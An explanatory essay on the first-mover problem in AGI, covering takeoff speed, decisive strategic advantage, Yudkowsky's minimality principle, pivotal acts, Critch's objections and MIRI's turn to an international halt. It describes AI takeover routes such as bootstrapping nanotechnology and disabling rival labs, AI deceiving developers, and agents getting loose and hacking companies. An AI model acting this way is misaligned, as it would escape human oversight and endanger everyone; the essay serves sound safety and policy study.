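# The first-mover problem in advanced AI: why the first system built may face a uniquely dangerous window

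## What the first-mover problem is

The first-mover problem concerns the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the first AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The argument is that this system would be dangerous because its developers might fail to control it, and the more powerful it is, the more harm a failure could do. But a weak system could do nothing about the AGIs that other developers, some of them less careful, would build within months. The first AGI therefore has to be weak enough to be safe and strong enough to deal with the danger from later systems, and it is not obvious that any level of power meets both conditions. The dangerous window is the time between the first AGI and the point at which later systems no longer threaten catastrophe.

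### The terms of the argument

An AGI would be a single system that could, say, draft a commercial lease, trace a fault in a bank's software and design a drug trial, each about as well as a professional. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set a higher standard in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where an AGI must match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would be far better than the best people in nearly every field, and perhaps, they write, "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice".

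Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and early writer on the risk, gave an example of what such a system might do in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). A very fast mind works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and pays or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that builds better ones, and within about a week the system has its own manufacturing tools. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had only imagined this route, and a smarter mind would presumably find a better one.

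Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) is an old illustration of how this can fail. It appears in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. Williamson's machines follow a directive to serve people and guard them from harm by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising anyone who resists. The machines work as designed, but their makers gave them a goal that differed from the one they intended, and the machines were powerful enough for the difference to be more than a nuisance.

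The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A slow takeoff leaves time to negotiate treaties and try several approaches in turn, while in a fast one only preparations already in place can help.

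Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, and the reasoning rests on a simple ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the design effort going into it ("optimization power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"):

dI/dt = O / R

At first people supply nearly all of the effort. As the system improves, it can do more of the design work itself, and at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, it contributes more than everyone else together. If recalcitrance then stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more capable, growth is faster still. In Bostrom's worked case, outside effort alone doubles capability every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. With I for capability and c for the constant outside effort, the equation past the crossover becomes dI/dt = (c + I) × I. The next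 doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover. Bostrom meant this as an illustration, and physical limits would eventually slow the growth. The result depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance instead rose in proportion to capability, a system improving itself by its own effort would gain only a fixed amount each month.

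A developer's lead is the time a follower would need to match that developer's current capability. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one 49 months later, in 1949. Bostrom lists six twentieth-century technologies over which the superpowers competed, with gaps ranging from about one month for putting a person in space to 60 months for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Leads in AI are currently a matter of months.

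### Decisive strategic advantage

Whether a few months' lead matters depends on what the leader can do with it. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, in which the leading project has a superiority in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Even a slower takeoff, with rivals advancing at the same time, could produce one. In Bostrom's example, a project takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, nine months to reach the crossover and three more after it, and it starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. When it finishes, the rival is six months into the same process and three months short of the crossover. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has become enormous, and the leader could use those months to disable the competing project for good.

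Imitation tends to narrow the leader's advantage. Followers copy a leader's ideas, hire its staff and spy on it, and even the news that something works encourages others to try it. Bostrom accepts this but doubts that imitation always helps followers more as the gap widens. A developer that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, much as a racing cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. A leader that is an AI system might also leak less information, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

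Clean historical cases of a decisive strategic advantage are hard to find. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities in its first year with the atomic bomb, while it was the only country that had one. Another participant, writing as Lumifer, doubted this. The Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, and it might have responded to the ruin of a few more cities by sending its armies west. Fox's other example was Cortés and Pizarro, who brought down empires with a few hundred men each, but they also had many local allies and carried diseases to which the defenders had no immunity. These objections don't rule out a decisive strategic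 advantage, but they show how much an apparent case can owe to circumstances other than better technology. The claim about AI therefore has to rely more on the argument about takeoff speed than on precedent.

### A prize and a danger in one machine

The first-mover problem is that a failure with the first AGI could harm everyone, and there may be no next company to learn from it. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky described the requirement as getting the system right "on the first try", and doing so before somebody else builds one to a lower standard. The problem differs from first-mover advantage in business, where the company that opens a market may gain customers, patents and a familiar name before competitors arrive. If that company fails, its investors lose their money and the next company studies what went wrong.

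Being first is still valuable in the AI case. Yudkowsky's chapter defines a "first-mover effect" as a situation in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first passes some key threshold of intelligence. This assumes that the first AI past the threshold could wipe out humanity if it were unfriendly, Yudkowsky's word at the time for misaligned. It also assumes that, if the AI were friendly, the same level of ability would let it prevent a hostile AI from arising or doing harm, or find some other way to keep humanity safe. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival and reaches nanotechnology six hours before it, which gives it enough time to disable the rival's research. An AI that can do this to a competing laboratory can also do it to the laboratory that built it. Whether the ability protects people or destroys them depends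 on the AI's alignment, which its developers cannot yet be sure of.

Rendall and colleagues argue that if a superintelligence escaped control, it would itself be the winner, and both the country that built it and that country's rivals would lose. They are responding to President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", an example of how political talk about winning the AI race tends to mention only the benefits.

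### From Good to the wiki entry

Both halves of the idea appear in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Its abstract opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good meant a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition in *Technological Singularity* (1993), but other retellings omit it. Good was therefore urging the early construction of a machine that he did not assume would be safe. In a 1959 passage that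 Muehlhauser reproduces, he had already written that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

The argument from competition appeared in 1966, a year after Good's paper. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, an author named Cade expected nations to build superhuman machines because any nation led by one would quickly rise to world domination. Cade thought that if the West held back, somebody else would go ahead. He also saw that if a government restricted the information its machine received, the machine would make poor decisions, but lifting the restrictions would in effect hand it the country. This is quite close to the first-mover problem, but it doesn't include the idea of using the first machine to deal with the others safely.

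In 2008, Yudkowsky divided strategies for surviving AI by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everyone, and he thought these unworkable. Some need a majority and take decades. Others need only one group with enough talent and money. With a first-mover effect, a single group could in theory solve the problem, because it would have to succeed only once, in one place.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky also explains why building a safe but weak AI would not solve the problem. A system kept below some fixed level of ability makes no difference to the outcome if it can neither defeat the unrestricted systems that others build nor prevent their construction. Humanity would keep building AIs until one was a superintelligence, good or bad. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in AI ability were the most likely course, but admitted that he could offer no precise calculation to support this. If no such jump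 came, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly.

The argument reached its present form in a wiki entry of a few hundred words, Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle* (2017). It describes a situation in which "building a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous", and in which the AGIs that come immediately after the first will destroy the world six months later unless the first prevents it. In 2008 the great power of a friendly AI was mostly good news, enough to end disease altogether and to solve nearly any other problem. By 2017 each increment of power was an added danger, which developers should accept only as far as the AGIs that follow make it necessary. Yudkowsky did not derive the six months or the claim that danger rises with every increment. The entry's advice assumes both, so anyone who doubts them has reason to doubt the advice.

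### Where AI stands in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. These systems can work alone on software and research tasks for long stretches and produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check, but their reliability is uneven. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that the length of task OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the model's launch in September. When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No developer is generally agreed to have passed the threshold, though Rendall and colleagues note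 that a few people think AGI has already arrived.

Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Huxiu contrasts four definitions in use, based on economic value, learning efficiency, a profile of cognitive abilities, and speeding up scientific research. A system could meet one definition but not another. For the first-mover problem, the label matters less than whether a system can cause a catastrophe and whether it can prevent one that somebody else's system would cause. A model could qualify as AGI under any of the four definitions without having either ability.

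### Four positions

People who take the problem seriously disagree about how to respond to it, and some people deny that it will arise. In 2017 Yudkowsky proposed the minimality principle, under which the first AGI should counter the danger from followers with whichever plan requires the least dangerous thinking from it. Another position is that a careful developer should try to get there first, because somebody will and a careful leader can use its lead to work on safety. In a debate with Yudkowsky that he describes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the economist Robin Hanson denied that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. If he is right, no single first system will matter so much. Rendall and colleagues argue that nobody should race to be first, since the United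 States might lose the race, set off a war by running it, or win and find that no human controls the result.

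## The argument that the first system should do as little as possible

The minimality principle takes for granted that the first AGI must act against its followers, and it concerns how to do so at the least risk. Yudkowsky stated it in two short paragraphs, which come apart into five steps:

1. Whoever builds the first sufficiently advanced AI does so in an extremely dangerous situation, where a slightly more powerful AI is slightly more dangerous.
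2. Other AGIs will follow at once, and unless something prevents it they will destroy the world about six months later.
3. The first AGI can prevent this, and it could do so in more than one way.
4. How dangerous a plan is depends mainly on the kind of thinking it requires from the AGI.
5. The first AGI should therefore carry out whichever plan requires the least dangerous thinking.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which Yudkowsky leaves unstated. If the followers were harmless, the safest plan would be to leave the machine off, and if nothing could stop them, there would be no plans to choose from. The same rule of doing as little as possible applies to the AGI's thinking, so it should use dangerous but sometimes necessary kinds of thought as rarely as it can.

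In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also give it as few capabilities as will do the job. Each capability they have to align adds difficulty and another point of failure. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than they intended. Bensinger was correcting a misreading of a fundraising post in which MIRI (2017) called the system it hoped somebody would build a "minimal aligned AGI". Some readers took this to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers should do a little safety work and then deploy.

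### Why the thinking matters more than the actions

Yudkowsky warns that the plan with the fewest risky-looking physical actions may not be the least dangerous. Suppose the developers of the first AGI want to stop a rival's data centre. They could ask the AGI to design a device that disables the chips. This sabotage looks alarming, but it gives the AGI only an engineering problem to solve. They could instead ask the AGI to persuade the rival's directors to close the data centre. By Yudkowsky's measure, this peaceful plan may well be more dangerous, because the AGI has to predict how particular people will react and search psychology, law, money and the press for whatever will move them. An AI that is good at this could use the same skills on its own operators.

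Yudkowsky's example is about how widely the AGI searches. An AI that looks for ways to cut a building's electricity bill within the domain of heating and cooling will come up with better insulation or a new thermostat setting. If it searches every domain it knows, the options also include tampering with the meter and getting the tenants evicted. Yudkowsky would limit routine operations to searching one domain. Searches across all domains would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to approve each one and check the results before the AGI went any further.

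This approach aims to keep the AGI from searching for harmful plans, which is safer than letting it find them and relying on a filter. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky summarizes this as "don't run the search" and explains why it is hard. A general intelligence doesn't have separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its developers can't limit one ability and leave the other intact. More ability also helps with almost any goal, so the developers would have to suppress the system's reasons for acquiring it throughout the design. If abilities mostly can't be separated, the least dangerous way of thinking that still does the job may be nearly as dangerous as the rest.

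### Machines that stop when the job is done

One design that follows from this principle is a task-directed AGI, which carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the wiki where Yudkowsky published much of his work on alignment, contrasts this design with what Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. A task-directed AGI can ask its users what they meant, and it needs only enough power for the current task. Its developers have to explain one job to it, which may be easier than explaining everything that people value. The page suggests this might only take the alignment problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The design also tempts whoever gives the orders to misuse the AGI, because they control a very powerful system for as long as it runs.

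Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the design gives up much competitiveness for little extra safety. An AI that has to consult people on every medium-term decision soon becomes impractical, especially once people need other AIs to help them decide and those AIs need instructions too. Christiano would let the AI predict what its user would have said. Even a rough prediction should be enough to rule out the user ordering their own death. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search for proposals the user would approve might find one that the user would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build safely. If Christiano is right about the lost competitiveness, the developer of a task-directed AGI would lose its lead while the system waited for answers.

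A limited task doesn't guarantee limited effort. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AGI ordered to paint one car pink. Its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing to the score. But the AGI can never be quite certain that a car is pink. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success outranks one with a 0.999 chance, so the AGI might keep painting cars, and use up all the energy it could reach, for ever smaller gains in certainty. An obvious fix is to let it accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. It could then stop early, but it wouldn't have to, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance would also pass. So would a plan to build a second AI without such restraint.

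The designers want mild optimization, meaning an AGI that paints the car and then stops because it isn't trying that hard. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a partial version called a quantilizer. Roughly, it ranks the outcomes that could occur if the AI took no special action and aims for a random one from the best 1%. This makes any single outcome at most 100 times likelier, so a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance can't become likelier than one in ten million. The same limit applies to successes, so a one-in-a-million chance that every follower stops of its own accord can rise only to one in ten thousand. Because a quantilizer stays so close to the ordinary course of events, it is poorly suited to changing that course, which is the job it would have under the minimality principle.

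### The pivotal act

That job is called a pivotal act. In the debate about followers, the term means a single action by the first AGI or its developers that ends the danger from those followers. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it more broadly, as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", and asks readers not to stretch the definition. Many have stretched it anyway. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread quickly after 2020, mostly among people who had picked it up from context and never read the definition.

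Arbital explains the idea with a deck of cards. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, a black ace is one that turns out badly, and cards are dealt until an ace appears. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and no number of them ends the game. A card that changed the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be welcome but not pivotal. The page lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis among the achievements that would not be pivotal.

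One pivotal act would be to copy fifty researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them 5,000 years to work on alignment in the six months before the followers arrive. Another would be to make some people much smarter than anyone alive today, and a third would be to prevent all hostile superintelligences, at least for a while. A perfectly safe AI that can do none of this is trivial to build. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Developers of a limited AI need a pivotal act that it can perform without most of the dangerous abilities. Such acts are hard to find because most interesting tasks seem to require general intelligence.

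### The first critical try

The minimality principle matters more if developers can't build a strong AGI, watch it fail and repair it. Yudkowsky argues that they can't in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He writes that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anybody runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. An AI might reach that level by being able to build nanomachinery, or to write something smarter than itself and run it on computers it has hacked. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but they couldn't learn from a fatal mistake once an AI has reached that level.

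Yudkowsky expects that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he thinks the developers of the first AGI will have neither. He guesses that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. He would settle for an AGI that performed some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

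Yudkowsky had already explained in late 2013 why he doubted that testing could solve this problem, in a discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. If a thousand independent samples from the same distribution had all gone well, he would happily trust the next one. But he argued that a real-world run after ten thousand simulated ones is not another sample from the same distribution, because a superintelligence in the real world has options it never had in the tests. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt doubted that a well-built system would make good decisions ten thousand times and then suddenly a terrible one. He pointed out that a brain usually keeps working when it loses a part, because no single part makes the decisions. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wasn't convinced that an AI with components nobody could see inside would necessarily be dangerous.

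*AGI Ruin* adds that some faults may not exist in the weaker systems at all. An AI can't behave well to deceive its developers until it is clever enough to think of doing so. Yudkowsky guesses that deception will appear about midway among the problems that superintelligence brings, so about half of them would appear later. He acknowledges that this guess rests on ignorance. Researchers can also try to provoke such faults early to study them.

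Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the single try central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they compare alignment to launching a space probe that engineers can't reach to repair. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a summer in which OpenAI's agents got loose on the internet and hacked other companies. None of those agents could kill everybody, so none of the incidents was a critical try, and the developers could investigate what happened. People who expect gradual progress think a long run of such failures will teach developers most of what they need to know.

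### An example with numbers

A small calculation shows when a middling system is the best choice. Let r be the chance that the first system itself causes a catastrophe, s the chance that it ends the danger from followers if it doesn't, and q the chance that followers cause a catastrophe if nothing stops them. For the world to survive, the first system must do no fatal harm, and then either it ends the danger or it fails to and the followers happen to do no fatal harm either:

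Survival = (1 − r) × (s + (1 − s)(1 − q))

The numbers below are invented.

| First system | Own risk (r) | Chance of ending the danger (s) | Survival if q = 80% | Survival if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 5% | 24% | 89% |
| Middle | 15% | 70% | 65% | 82% |
| Strong | 50% | 99% | 50% | 50% |

For the middle system with dangerous followers, the calculation is 0.85 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20), or about 0.65. The weak system is far safer in itself, but it leaves the world exposed to the systems that follow. When followers are mostly harmless, the middle system's extra 13 points of risk bring little benefit, and the weak system is better. The two are equally good when q is about 19%. The strong system never beats the middle one, even if followers are certain to cause a catastrophe.

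Yudkowsky's premise that the followers will destroy the world means q is 100%. The chance of survival is then 5% with the weak system, 60% with the middle one and 50% with the strong one. As he words the principle, a plan either prevents the catastrophe or doesn't, and developers should choose the safest plan that does. But when plans succeed only with some probability, the best one may still fail fairly often. The middle system gives the best chance of survival even though it fails to end the danger 30% of the time.

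The calculation treats the three numbers as independent, although a developer in a hurry would probably raise r, and followers who felt threatened might raise q. It also assumes that a middle system exists.

### Whether a middle system exists

Yudkowsky's answer in *AGI Ruin* is "There are no pivotal weak acts." A weak act is one that an AI could perform without being powerful enough to do serious harm. Preventing everyone else from building an AGI takes a lot of power, because the people resisting are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. If the developers could work out how to do it themselves, they wouldn't need to wait for an AGI, so they must rely on one that can do what they were nowhere near working out. He compares running such an AGI to running a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only as long as its design keeps it safe.

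His example of the power required is "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI. He says that he doesn't advocate this and that it slightly overstates the power needed. But an AI that could send nanomachines to find every GPU on Earth would clearly be capable enough to be lethal, and he thinks the same is true of an AI that could carry out any realistic alternative. An AI that only posted well-argued comments on social media would be safe, but it wouldn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

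This argument rests partly on the fact that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none, which is fairly thin evidence. In a reply to a later post by Andrew Critch, a reader who agreed with Yudkowsky that some pivotal act is probably necessary wrote that there had been very little serious analysis of the possibilities. That reader preferred using an AGI to create fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI projects and intervene before anything dangerous happened, without mass destruction of property. The argument also moves quickly from the claim that people can't do something to the claim that only a dangerous mind could. People fail at some jobs because they lack enough time or workers. An AI that did the ordinary work of a hundred thousand security engineers would be doing something no developer can do today, even if an engineer could follow all of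 its thinking. However, nobody has shown that such work could stop a determined rival.

If there is no middle system, the choice between the weak and strong systems depends on how risky the strong one is. With q at 80% and the strong system's own risk at 50%, the strong system gives a 50% chance of survival and the weak one 24%. If the strong system's risk is 95%, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view of present methods, its chance falls to 5%, below the weak system's 24%. If followers are also certain to be lethal, both systems give only about a 5% chance.

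### Critch's objection

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the first group builds a safe AGI and the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But Critch rejects the idea that the first group should therefore use its AGI to shut down the others by force, whether by hacking them, destroying their hardware or threatening to do so. Critch objects to how such a plan would affect the people who hold it and everyone who hears of it.

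A company that intended to use its AGI to destroy rivals' equipment would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and as it grew, its own staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Once it had a powerful system, there would be pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could interfere. Employees would also leave and talk. Rival companies would learn that somebody planned to destroy their equipment, perhaps with their engineers standing next to it, and they would take more risks to get to AGI first. The plan would therefore speed up the race it was meant to end, long before anyone had an AGI to carry it out.

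Critch also thinks the argument for force has a gap, because a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and those people can then help bring in regulation, so the company needn't do everything itself at the last minute. Critch would even like humanity to have devices that can disable runaway AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI companies aren't the ones planning to build them.

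In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch accepted Yudkowsky's claim that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act, and saw this as another reason for no single group to attempt one. Several states and companies could instead each bring about part of the same change. Critch's example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI.

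Yudkowsky replied that this sounded gentler only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening any such scheme is. Another commenter suspected that a pulse emitter would in practice be a missile, in which case a false alarm in another country could start a war.

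Others thought Critch was too hopeful about outsiders. One reader of the first post observed that people who discuss pivotal acts usually picture a world where most organisations don't care about the danger, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter who proposed the fast-running copies distinguished two meanings of "safer", since a careful AGI project that renounces drastic action might do less damage itself but leave the world in more danger. Similarly, when American regulators blocked early Covid tests, they made it less likely that a test would do harm, but the lack of testing did much more harm. On the other side, one participant put the chance that an act planned this way would turn out to be the solution at only 2–5%.

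Much of this disagreement is about q, the risk from followers. Suppose Critch is right that planning a pivotal act makes everybody more reckless, so that the middle system's own risk rises from 15% to 30% and q rises from 80% to 90%. The chance of survival with the middle system then drops from 65% to 51%, which is still about twice the chance with the weak system if nobody plans a pivotal act and q stays at 80%. For the weak system to do as well, demonstrations and regulation would have to bring q down to about 50%. Critch thought there were many workable ways to regulate AI, while most defenders of pivotal acts thought governments would do far too little. Nobody in the exchange had much evidence about how governments would respond, because hardly any governments had been asked to act by 2022.

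### MIRI turns to an international halt

In 2017 MIRI thought that if things went well, it would most likely be because a project with a large lead had followed something close to the minimality principle. The project would build a task-directed AGI with as few capabilities as the task allowed, and use it to develop some technology that ended the "acute risk period". Humanity could then take its time over the harder questions. The project would need tight security, trustworthy leaders and a detailed understanding of how its system worked. MIRI didn't believe that any existing project met all these conditions, and it was not proposing to build the AGI itself.

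MIRI no longer recommends this route. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed, and they spent the next two years looking for another plan. In 2023 their main objective became an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until then they had placed much more hope in using an aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI, though little of the necessary technical work existed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would "hit the brakes". After the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected.

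MIRI has held to this position since. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) ends its list of key points by claiming that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still avert catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) drafts terms that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) still held that catastrophe was the most likely result if anyone built a superhuman AI with current methods.

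The change is consistent with the minimality principle. If every first system strong enough to help would probably kill everyone, the least dangerous plan is to build none of them and work on q directly. Yudkowsky and Soares still favor one of the old pivotal acts, but without the AGI. They would like humanity to use the time gained by a halt to make some people much more intelligent, and to leave alignment to them. But Yudkowsky had explained in *AGI Ruin* why a halt is hard. If the powerful actors all hold back, weaker ones still catch up as chips and algorithms improve, so restraint only postpones the deadline unless progress in both stops worldwide.

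## The case for a careful developer getting there first

Some people share MIRI's fear of AGI but don't expect governments to agree on a halt. They argue that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, it should be a developer that takes the danger seriously and has enough of a lead to address it. That developer's system might still cause a catastrophe, but their argument requires only that it be less likely to do so than the system that would otherwise come first.

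### Why a company would build what it fears

Anthropic is the best-known company to hold this view. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 describes its work as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The company's earlier *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gives a more practical reason: some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need those models to study them. Selling access to the models pays for the research and gives the company a chance to contribute when governments write rules.

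A company could get most of these benefits from second or third place. It could study a model slightly behind the best one, and lawmakers would still listen to it. Being first still matters because the leading developer decides how much care goes into the first dangerous system.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected a race with China and thought a lead of a year or two would let the United States spend part of that time on alignment, while a lead of a month or two would leave no room for caution. He warned that poor security at the American labs would let China obtain their secrets. He also expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. At the end of 2026, private companies still run the leading American projects.

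Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, makes the case for democracies in general. Amodei thinks another year or two of progress at the present rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A nation with 100 million such minds could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips and the machines that make them, denies both to adversaries, and admits other countries as they meet its standards.

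No measured lead in AI comes close to three years, though in a takeoff like the one Bostrom imagined, a few months could matter just as much. Amodei also wants independent testers to examine every frontier model for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He wants the government to be able to block a model that fails, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Rules like these slow a country's companies down, which is easier for the country to accept if it is well ahead.

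### Burning the lead

The plan for using such an advantage is called burning the lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest follower. It works at full speed until its AI is close to the level at which a failure could be catastrophic. Then it stops making the AI more capable and moves its staff and computers to safety work. The staff test whether the model deceives them, build systems to monitor it, and use it to do alignment research. Meanwhile, the follower keeps advancing. Shortly before the follower catches up, the developer resumes capability work, using whatever it has learned.

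A developer with a six-month lead could stop completely for six months before the follower drew level. If it slowed to half speed instead, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, and the developer would make six months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, it would reach every later stage six months later than it otherwise could have. The lead therefore allows six months of delay, however the developer spreads it out, as long as the follower's own pace doesn't change. In practice it allows less, because no developer would want to return to full speed with its rival exactly level.

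The timing of the pause matters as well. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, recommends saving most of the delay for late in the takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and the AIs are clever enough to do much of the safety research themselves. The project, a small group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, is confident that aggressive slowing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. It calls this milestone the Automated Coder, and its members' median estimates for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030.

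*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* sets out a similar sequence for an imaginary company called Magma. Until AI has sped up the company's software research more than about threefold, Magma should increase its capabilities aggressively and put most of its safety resources into preparation, which means warning others about the risks, getting ready to use its AI for safety research, and building extreme security. After that, Magma aims for one of three outcomes: further development that AI carries out safely, a long pause that other developers join, or self-destruction. The advice to scale aggressively is uncomfortable because a careful company following it looks much the same from outside as a careless one.

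### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project and its collaborators sort strategies for reaching AGI into lettered plans, and the meanings of the letters have changed. Marsh uses the older meanings in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the project's blog. The newer meanings come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's scenario of a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, explains them in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026.

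| Plan | Older version (Marsh) | Newer version (80,000 Hours) |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down, and each can verify that the other complies | The same, with AI research open to inspection |
| B | The US government builds a lead of at least a year, spends it on automated alignment research, and sabotages projects that won't cooperate | The US spends its lead on modest safety rules and also sabotages Chinese AI |
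| C | A somewhat worried company gathers computing power to get ahead, then slows down, with little government involvement | The US spends its lead on modest safety rules, without sabotage |
| D | Companies race, and the leader isn't concerned about alignment | Companies race as fast as they can |

"Burn the lead" referred to Plan B in the older version and refers to Plan C in the newer one. Kokotajlo also describes Plan S, which would shut down development altogether. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the world is still mostly on Plan D.

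Both versions of Plan B involve using up a lead on safety work and attacking followers. In Marsh's account, the American government works with any willing AGI project, builds the most capable AGIs that people can still control, and sets them to work on alignment. Meanwhile, sabotage keeps unwilling projects, such as Chinese ones, from catching up. Plan C doesn't include attacks on followers, so the safety work has to be finished before they catch up. In Kokotajlo's version of Plan C, the rules can't slow American companies by more than a few months, because otherwise China wins. Plan A doesn't depend on a lead, since the main competitor slows down too.

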